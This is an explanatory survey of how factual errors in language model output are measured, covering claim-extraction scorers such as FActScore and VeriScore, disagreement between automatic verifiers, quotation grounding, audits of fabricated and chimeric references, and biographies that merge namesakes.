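A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-documented people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography than at the start. An automatic version that replaced the human checkers with a language model estimated the scores with less than 2% error.

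Those systems are long outdated, but newer ones still add claims that their sources do not support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which models summarize a document they are given. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6%.

The formula depends on three assumptions: that whether the source supports a fact is indisputable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy these fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open models, keeps all three. Equal weighting is the hardest to accept in practice, since a two-fact biography that gets a man's birthplace right but wrongly calls him a murderer scores 50%. The formula also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise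 its score by writing less.

### How VeriScore picks out claims

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method to other subjects by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps that replace pronouns and vague references with names and discard claims irrelevant to the question.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports several faults in SAFE. On five texts, SAFE's relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant. SAFE also extracted opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The first two are easy to support, so the sentence gains two points even if the praise is baseless.

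The program VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. Its developers define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify the people, things or events involved. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore one claim with three parts. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

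VeriScore processes a text with a sliding window. A language model receives one marked sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and extracts claims only from the marked sentence. The neighboring sentences let the model replace a pronoun such as "he" with a name. If the text answers a question, the program puts the question at the start of every window. Otherwise, in paragraphs of more than five sentences, it adds the paragraph's first sentence.

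For example, the last sentence of the invented passage about Teodor Halvik begins "His notebooks", and the three sentences before it refer to him only as "he". The paragraph has seven sentences, so the program adds the first, which names Halvik. A name given only two paragraphs earlier would still be missing.

Some claims lose part of their meaning when a program splits them. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking whether the victory solidified the reputation. A text that joins true details into a false account can therefore score well.

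### A worked score

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and collects the title, link and short extract that Google displays for up to ten results. It labels a claim supported if the results support every part of it and contradict none. It labels a claim contradicted if some result contradicts at least one part and no result supports that part. A claim is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides.

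The score, which VeriScore takes over from SAFE, also penalizes answers that contain too little. Let |C| be the number of claims extracted from an answer and S the number supported. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for completeness, which Song and colleagues set at the median number of claims in all models' answers to prompts of the same kind. Then

precision P = S / |C|

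recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose VeriScore extracts seven claims from the Halvik passage: his birth year, his death year, his service on Skarn from 1899 to 1925, the letter to his sister, the coffee, the location of the notebooks in the national library, and the sound proof inside them. It drops the opinion, the advice, the ghost and the vague remark about influence. If the search results support the birth and death years, the service and the location of the notebooks, then S = 4 and P = 4/7. With K = 5, R = 4/5 and the score is 0.67.

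When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K), which here gives 8/12, or 0.67. Adding the sentence "Skarn is an island" raises the score to 10/13, or 0.77, although the rest of the passage is no more reliable. Deleting the three unsupported claims instead raises it to 8/9, or 0.89. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors longer answers.

### What "unsupported" hides

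In this example, the search found nothing about the letter, the coffee or the proof. The score would have been the same if the search had found that Halvik had no sister, that he never drank coffee, and that his proof was wrong.

Song and colleagues had three people judge 320 claims against search results, with these outcomes:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
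| Inconclusive, no evidence for some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

Since so few claims were contradicted, they merged the last three rows into one category, "unsupported", for the rest of their work. This category contains 144 claims, or 45% of the total, but the search found clear evidence against only 9 of them. Taking 45% as the error rate would therefore treat missing evidence as proof that a claim is false.

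The researchers also tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims themselves. Two were too vague to check. The full web page supported one, though Google's extract from it did not. Further searching found weak evidence against one more and left the other 11 undecided. A little more effort would therefore not expose most of the inconclusive claims as false, and it showed few of them to be true.

Min and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2023 when they examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that checkers had marked as not supported. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For 7, the relevant page lacked something it would probably have mentioned if the claim were true, such as a film in an actor's filmography. Another 5 were subjective, and the checkers had marked 3 others wrongly.

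*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a program that instead groups unverifiable claims with supported ones, rejecting a claim only if its verifier refutes it. Of the 320 claims above, VeriScore's rule would pass 55% and this rule would pass 97%. To estimate how many wrong claims the program had accepted, the researchers had a clinical expert judge 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts.

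Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, keep three verdicts: supported, unsupported and undecidable. They use "unsupported" for claims that the evidence shows to be wrong, which are refuted claims in the terms used here. Their program refines its search query over five rounds before it decides. With U refuted claims, D undecidable claims and V verifiable claims in all, the answer's "hallucination score" is

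H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

A higher score is worse. The Halvik passage, with three undecidable claims out of seven, gets 0.57, and would get 1.13 if all three were refuted. The square root keeps long answers from hiding their errors among correct claims, since doubling the length with the same proportion of errors raises the score by 41%. The researchers chose the weight of 0.5 from reading examples, and there is no reason to think that an undecidable claim is half as bad as a false one in every field.

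Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had fewer refuted claims than a smaller version but more undecidable ones, largely because it used words like "solid" and "well-known". Counting only supported claims hid this difference and made the larger model look about as factual as the smaller one, or less so.

More recent programs keep the three verdicts in different ways. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, checks each claim twice, once for grounding and once against outside evidence. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the claim is both ungrounded and refuted, and it separately reports claims that are true but ungrounded. The distinction matters in practice because the share of grounded claims in answers from the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 86% in one software setup and 44% in another.

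*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid unnecessary splitting. The program draws a graph of the people, things and dates in a sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three steps apart, the program checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each connection, rewrites the undecided ones as new claims, and searches again. It beat earlier methods on average across five language models. The program can label a claim supported, refuted or undecided, but its main experiments again merge the last two.

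### Why verifiers disagree

The choice of checking method can matter more than the choice of model. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored the same GPT-4o answers to their hardest prompts with four methods. The share of claims rated as supported was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with their own method and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The methods differ in how they split answers into claims and how they treat missing evidence. When Factcheck-GPT finds no evidence, it relies on what its language model learned in training.

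Verifiers can disagree even when they check the same claims against the same evidence. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which summarizes discussions on the forum site Reddit. They used two models to check 2,000 claims against users' comments. MiniCheck, which was built for this kind of checking, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Goyal and colleagues accepted neither model's figure as the true rate, but put more trust in comparisons between topics, since both models found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance.

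Most of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged were also flagged by MiniCheck, as one would expect if MiniCheck were mainly stricter. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that strictness explains much of the disagreement. Goo, Kim and colleagues ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the verifiers on 208 human-labeled scientific claims. The most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims but flagged only 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and flagged 97%. When they adjusted three verifiers to flag the same share of unsupported claims, the three performed about equally well.

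Goo and colleagues stress that verifiers agree poorly on which citations to flag. They measured agreement by doubling the number of citations that both verifiers flagged and dividing by the sum of the numbers that each flagged. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and the scores were between 0.27 and 0.30. But if one verifier flags 3% of citations and another flags 18%, the score cannot exceed 0.29, even if the stricter one flags everything the lenient one does. Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the verifiers are flagging citations haphazardly.

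A verifier's error rates also depend on the text it checks. The strictest verifier rejected three quarters of the good claims in the labeled set. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations in the AI-written answers, but no verifier flagged much more than 18%. Correcting a score for verifier error therefore requires labeled examples that resemble the text being checked.

Verifiers with almost the same accuracy can differ in how often they accept unsupported claims, the error that matters most to a reader. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a specialized verifier, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, on 495 claims. Jev judged 80% of them correctly and Astra 78%. Of the 198 claims that people had marked unsupported, Jev accepted 46 and Astra 28. Both accepted 24, compared with the 6 or 7 expected if their errors were independent. Using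 both verifiers therefore catches more unsupported claims than using one, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

Requiring two verifiers to agree can also make the results worse. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested this on 2,035 scientific claims, recording "not enough evidence" whenever a small specialized model and a larger language model disagreed. The best language model's score, which averages performance on the three verdicts, fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The small model, which scored only 0.32 alone, often overturned correct verdicts by disagreeing. The program in *GauntletScore* uses agreement more selectively, requiring two readings to agree before it accepts that a source contradicts a claim. It also counts evidence from a shared origin only once. It matched the best published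 checkers on a standard benchmark.

### The claim and the thing tested

All of these programs test a rewritten claim against a few search results, rather than the writer's own sentence. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) distinguish the claim an author makes from the artefact a tool examines, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. A good tool checks the artefact reliably, but it cannot show that the artefact matches the claim.

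Mathematics gives the clearest cases because its checking tools are so good. If an AI system translates the proof in Halvik's notebooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean accepts it, then the formal theorem is proved. But the translation may have changed the theorem, for instance by turning "odd" into "prime", and Lean would accept a valid proof of the changed version. Eigner and colleagues cite a case in which a formal estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the original had m + 4. The AI system may also have kept the theorem but replaced a faulty argument with a better one. The theorem is then true, but nobody has checked the claim that the notebooks contain a sound proof.

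Checkers that misread a claim in the same way will agree, so their agreement does not reveal the mistake. Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. They also have the program translate each artefact literally back into ordinary language. A person can then see, for example, that a script tested a general formula only for a = 2 and b = 3. Noticing this takes much less expertise than reading the script, although the back-translation can be wrong too. A person can also change one assumption and run the check again. If the check still passes when the assumption should matter, it never used that assumption. None of these methods is complete, because no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into formal mathematics is faithful, as Bastounis and colleagues have proved.

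A search tool can mislead a verifier even when its search works correctly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines an AI research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When asked for documents from 1920, the assistant's search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772, but the tool never fetched more than 20. Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters.

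Jeffries wrote false answers based on such output, for example that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and showed them to three AI verifiers with the tool's output. For three kinds of fault, the verifiers accepted the false answers all 90 times, but rejected them all 90 times when the output included a clear statement of its limits. Clear wording helped much less with a fourth fault, in which the numbers of documents looked like the numbers of scanned pages. Acceptance fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

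A further test used 46 false answers that AI agents had written themselves. The table shows how often verifiers accepted them.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The check needed both the better question and the missing facts, and the question alone did not help at all. Many of the "supported" verdicts were arguably right, since the answers agreed with the tool's output. So even when a program has checked every claim in a report, a reader still needs to know what the program was shown and how much of the available material that was.

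### What a quotation adds

A quotation lets the reader see the source's own words instead of a program's verdict on them. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 AI models could provide such quotations. The models received 222 invented clinical questions and relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked whether the quotations were genuine, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. A language model judged whether they supported the claims.

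When a claim had a genuine quotation, the quotation fully supported it 33.8% to 79.0% of the time, depending on the model. The table shows five of the models, and its figures are shares of all the claims each model made. For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

| Model | Genuine quotation | Full support | Full support after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
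| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Invented quotations were rare except in the smaller models. The usual problem was a genuine quotation that supported only part of the claim. For example, a line from the staff register saying that Halvik became keeper in 1899 would support the start of his service but not its end in 1925. The last column shows that the guidelines often contained the missing support, so the problem with a partly supported claim in this study was more often a poorly chosen quotation than a lack of grounding. As with any verifier, the exact percentages depend on how strict the judge was.

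A quotation lets a reader without medical training check a claim much faster. The reader can search the source, if it exists, for the exact words and compare the quotation with the claim detail by detail. If the claim gives a dose and the quotation doesn't, the dose still needs a source. An ellipsis is a good reason to open the original, since the missing words may include "not" or "except during pregnancy".

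In Goldman's terms, whether the guideline contains the quoted sentence is now an exoteric question, but whether the sentence applies to a particular patient usually remains esoteric. A doctor would know whether two technical terms in the claim and the quotation mean the same thing, whether another chapter makes an exception for people with kidney disease, or whether newer trials have made the recommendation out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quotations supported the claims, but did not ask doctors whether the answers were good advice.

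## Invented and recombined references

A reference is even easier to check than a quotation. If the passage about Halvik had cited a history of the Skarn lighthouse, a reader could look for the book in a library catalog without knowing anything about lighthouses. References have a fixed form that gives the authors, title, journal or publisher, year, and often a DOI (a permanent code that leads to the work's page online). Publishers and libraries also keep searchable records of published works.

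Readers seldom check citations, although citations tend to raise their trust in a text. Researchers have checked millions of references. Their results range from about one false reference in 700 to more than half, and much of this variation comes from how they defined and searched for false references.

### Four kinds of faulty reference

A totally invented reference corresponds to no publication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a reference to an article on virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The journal named in the reference is real, but it never published such an article.

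A chimeric reference combines plausible and partly real elements into a citation for a publication that doesn't exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*. The reference credits three psychologists with a 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health. The first author has published on that subject, the other two have published with the first, and the volume and page numbers are plausible for the cited journal. But the article doesn't exist, and the DOI, which begins like that journal's real ones, leads nowhere.

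Other references point to a real work but get some details wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) describes one that left out two names from the middle of a paper's list of six authors. People made such mistakes long before language models existed.

Where to draw the line between altered and chimeric references is a matter of judgment. Naddaf and Quill report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him under a title he did not recognize. The title resembled that of a paper he had posted online in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to his paper. A co-author of the dental article traced the reference to a language model's suggestion, and the journal corrected it.

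Finally, a reference may be correct in every detail but cite a work that does not support the claim. Every lookup then succeeds, so someone has to compare the claim with the source to find the problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider such references more common than references to nonexistent works, and much harder to detect.

### How to check a reference

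The following steps come mainly from İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, with additions from other audits.

1. Read the reference from the author's own file if possible. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, distributes the source files. Text extracted from a PDF often loses spaces. Publishers' databases have faults too. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed wrong, they found that 229 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's data.
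2. Resolve the identifier, which means following the DOI or arXiv number to see which work it belongs to.
3. Compare that work's title and authors with the reference. A working link is not enough. In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 33 invented references came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.
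4. Search several indexes for the title if the identifier is missing or does not settle the matter. No index is complete.
5. Record failed lookups separately. If a database does not answer, the reference is still unchecked, whereas a completed search that finds nothing is weak evidence against it.
6. Review the remainder by hand, using publishers' pages, the contents of the cited journal and a general web search.

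A complete list of contents is the best evidence at the last step, because a real article would almost certainly be in it. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked the full proceedings of a 2021 conference to confirm that a cited paper was not there. Denny and colleagues rejected one reference partly because no paper in the cited volume began on the given page.

An entry in Google Scholar is weaker evidence, because Google also creates entries from other papers' reference lists. An invented work can appear there just because somebody cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. The hand review is also slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 assistants and about a month to check 2,530 doubtful references.

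### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to any source. A reader then asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors. İlter re-examined the data and replaced the paper with a corrected version in November.

The original program read the references from PDF files. Its rule for recognizing a DOI allowed letters, dots, colons and slashes, so where the PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the program included the following text, and the resulting DOI did not resolve. Of 154 citations that the program labeled as broken links, 116 had DOIs with extra text attached and 33 had DOIs that were cut short. The program also misidentified pieces of tables and captions as references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

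For the corrected audit, İlter read 9,281 references from the authors' source files and followed the steps above.

| Outcome of the automatic checks | References |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 8,645 |
| Real work with a faulty identifier | 41 |
| Left for review by hand | 326 |
| Web pages, software and similar, or lookup failed | 269 |

Excluding the last row leaves 9,012 references. The hand review identified 13 of them (0.14%) as fabrications, of which nine were chimeric and four had no traceable original. Another four remained unresolved, and if all were false, the rate would rise to 0.19%. Most of the other references reviewed were real works, or reports, theses and blog posts that the program had failed to recognize as such.

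The original program flagged 939 citations, none of which was among the 13 fabrications. At least 652 of the flagged citations referred to real works, and 208 matched no reference in the source files. Nine of the fabrications were in papers from which the program had extracted nothing, and it missed the other four.

The corrected figure has weaknesses too. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from the AI model Claude, and no second person checked them. For 280 of the 326 references, the verdicts were based on the records already found and on general knowledge, without a new search. But these were mostly cases in which the authors matched or the source was a web page or report, and no plausible number of mistakes among them would restore the 17.0% figure.

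### One chimeric reference, element by element

One of the nine chimeric references cites a paper on REPE, a method for helping programs understand requests in several languages. The table compares this reference with the real paper.

| Element | The reference | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main title | "REPE" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners" |
| Subtitle | "Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Advancing Cross-Lingual SLU through Representation-Level and Prediction-Level Alignment" |
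| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Published in | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
| DOI | A code in the right form for the conference | A different code |

SLU stands for spoken language understanding, whose two standard tasks are intent detection and slot filling, so the false subtitle nearly paraphrases the real one. Both conferences are real and publish this kind of work. Both author lists include the surname Chen, but it is so common that this may be chance. A reader who knows the field could recognize the method, topic and conference, and see no reason to look further.

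Two of the other chimeric references give the correct arXiv number for the paper they distort. One cites Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who looks up the number finds the real Self-Refine paper and may take this as confirmation, even though the reference's authors and title are false. An identifier that leads to an unrelated paper is easier to notice.

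İlter tried to catch chimeric references by comparing authors. For every reference still in doubt, the program searched for the title again and compared the surnames of the best match's first three authors with those in the reference. This flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work, so there were no authors to compare. The program classed the other two as real papers by the same authors under a different title. A false reference can pass this way if it keeps the real authors and adds others, as some of the nine did. The comparison also flagged 65 other references, only two of which were fabricated.

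The 0.14% may also be too low because the program compared authors only for references that had failed its first check, which looked at titles. A reference with an exact real title and invented authors would have passed without further review. Of the 30 false references that Denny and colleagues found in computing education papers, 17 were of this kind, with a real title and at least some invented authors.

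### Estimates from millions of references

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives, too many to check by hand. Their program searched for each title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. They treated the unmatched rate from before the spread of language models as the normal level of error, and attributed any later excess to the models. They did not try to decide which of the unmatched references were invented.

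By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journals) and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law). Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, this gives 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Subtracting the earlier rate removes errors that stay constant, such as a steady share of badly extracted titles, but not errors that grow over time. For example, if authors now cite more very recent papers that the indexes lack, some of the excess will be real works. On the other hand, the program compared only titles, so it would have missed the 17 references with real titles and false authors. The estimate helps in judging the size of the problem, but it cannot show that a particular reference is false.

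Topaz and colleagues used a different method in an audit for the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found that the share of papers citing a non-existent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Topaz's team took its papers from PubMed Central, one of the four archives that Zhao and colleagues used. The team's figure of one in 458 papers is about 0.2%, but Zhao and colleagues estimated that the share of papers with an invented reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every archive. Much of this roughly ninefold gap is probably due to method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier.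 They flagged a reference only if the identifier's record did not match it and no major database contained the title, so they did not count invented references that lacked an identifier. Practical Neurology adds that they estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed.

### What counts as fabricated

Ansari sorted 100 false citations that GPTZero, which sells detection software, found in papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. He classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a valid identifier that belonged to a different paper, two contained unfilled blanks such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had little more than a plausible title.

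Recombination was more common in the other hand-checked collections, accounting for nine of İlter's 13 cases and 17 of Denny's 30. Part of the difference probably depends on how hard the checker looks for an original. Someone who searched only for the false title about REPE would find nothing and might call the reference a total fabrication. Ansari defines total fabrication as having no overlap with any real work, but the "John Smith and Jane Doe" reference names a real journal. He also reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of error, but his procedure required giving each citation a second category, which made that result almost inevitable.

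*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition: a reference is fake if its title, authors, place of publication, year or identifier doesn't match the record, with some allowance for different name formats and for papers that first appeared as preprints. İlter's audit found 41 real works with faulty identifiers and four with altered titles or names. Counting these as fake would raise the total from 13 to 58, and the rate from 0.14% to 0.64%.

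The definition matters even more in Naser (2026), *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Naser asked ten AI models for references on set topics and collected 69,557 of them. A program looked for the best match to each in three indexes and scored it from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

Each part is also scored from 0 to 100, and title similarity is the percentage of all the words in the two titles that appear in both. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across models.

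Suppose a model gives the right authors and year but omits a subtitle that makes up half the title. The reference scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, so a real paper counts as hallucinated. A reference with an exact title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and counts as real.

References that scored from 65 to 79 made up 58.3% of the "hallucinated" ones, though Naser himself labels them "probable real". An AI model with web search examined 75 of them and judged 71 to be genuine. Lowering the threshold for counting a reference as real to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from about 42% to 17%, and the range of rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The models did invent many references, but the higher figures consist mostly of real papers that the models cited imperfectly.

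### How often checking tools flag real references

Several free programs now check reference lists. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 faulty.

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
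| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious program flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Three documents are too few to rank the programs, but other audits also found false alarms. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' program flagged, 1,301 were valid, 490 cited websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid.

Artificial tests can make these tools look better than they are. Shi and colleagues built one test set by altering real references and another from errors in actual papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the artificial set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the other. Shi and colleagues' own system did much better on the second set, catching 95% of the fake references and flagging 5% of the real ones. But at those error rates, it would find about 12 of the 13 fabrications in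 İlter's 9,012 references and also flag about 460 real ones.

A paper is more likely to contain a false reference when several of its references are flagged than when only one is. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for the references of 17,842 papers from language technology conferences and reviewed the 2,950 papers with at least one flagged reference. They confirmed a false reference in 5% of the papers with one flagged reference, 61% of those with four, and all of those with nine or more.

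### Why the rates differ

İlter's two figures describe the same 50 papers, so the change from 17.0% to 0.14% comes entirely from the instrument. Other audits differ partly because they examined different things. Naser measured what models produce on request, whereas in published papers people chose many of the references themselves and could remove false ones. Early figures for references produced on request were even higher. According to *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, six studies of early versions of ChatGPT had found that 51% of 732 references were fabricated.

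Some audits measure fabrication by reference and others by paper. The 13 fabricated references in İlter's audit were 0.14% of the total, but they appeared in four of the 50 papers, or 8%. Survey papers have unusually long reference lists, so each has more chances to contain a fabricated reference.

The rates are much closer when people have reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. In computer science, the share of papers with a false reference was about 1% in the NeurIPS collection that Ansari used, 1.6% in the 2025 papers that Xu and colleagues examined, 2.3% at a 2026 computing education conference that Denny and colleagues examined, and 2.6% in the 2025 papers that Sakai and colleagues examined. The researchers still defined a false reference somewhat differently. Sakai and colleagues, for instance, accepted a reference with one wrong detail but rejected one with two.

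Zhao and colleagues' rate of false references for arXiv, 0.39%, may be compatible with İlter's lower rate of 0.14%. İlter's margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, treats every reference as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from only two papers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even in those two papers, İlter's worst, only about 2% of the references were false, so both would belong to the lightly affected group that Zhao and colleagues found growing fastest. This reduces the audits' apparent disagreement about whether false references are concentrated in a few papers or spread thinly over many.

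Several teams applied one method to successive years and still found a rise, so differences in definition do not explain it. Sakai and colleagues found false references in 20 papers (0.3%) from 2024 and 275 (2.6%) from 2025. Denny and colleagues found three false references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. Language models are the most likely cause of most of this increase, but false references existed before them. For example, a 2022 security paper cited the missing conference paper that Xu and colleagues searched for, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November that year.

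## True details joined into a false account

Fusion is the joining of real details into a false combination. It can happen across a whole passage, much as a chimeric reference can consist mostly of real parts and still be false. Suppose two men called Teodor Halvik lived at about the same time, and the one who left notebooks to the national library was a mathematician who never visited Skarn. The invented passage would then credit the lighthouse keeper with the mathematician's notebooks. A program that checked only the sentence about the notebooks would find them in the library's catalog under the right name and mark the claim as supported.

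In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community near Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had convictions related to internet luring and sexual assault. Google's AI summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac later sued Google, as reported in the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

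### Five hundred shared names

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, measured this error in models now long outdated. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people who share a name. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a search program retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, often about several of the namesakes, and a language model used the passages to write a biography with citations.

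In a paragraph about Dick Hanley, Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer, and the date of death belongs to another man of the same name, known for American football. Wikipedia supports every fact in the paragraph, so its FActScore (the share of a text's facts that the source supports) is 100%.

Another biography describes John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in 1935. It then adds a grammar school that a second John Hemming attended and an Oxford physics degree that a third earned. Its FActScore is also 100%.

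### Grouping the facts before checking them

Chiang and Lee's own measure, D-FActScore, has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts.
2. Group together the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Link each group to one real person, the one whose Wikipedia page supports the most facts in the group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

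If the set of facts A falls into groups A₁ to Aₙ, and Cᵢ is the page linked to group Aᵢ, then

D-FS(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ (number of facts in Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports)

The Hemming biography reads as the life of one man, so all its facts form a single group, and its D-FActScore is 71%. A paragraph of 21 facts, the average in the study, would get that score if the historian's page supported 15 of them. In the Halvik passage, the earlier search found support for four of the seven claims. If the notebooks belonged to the mathematician, only three would count as supported, and the score would fall from 57% to 43%.

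A text can cover several people without penalty if it clearly distinguishes them. One biography of "Joseph F. Smith" describes a Mormon leader born in 1838, then an American politician of the same name born in 1920. Readers can see that these are two men, so the facts form two groups, and the biography scores 87% on both measures.

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

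| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

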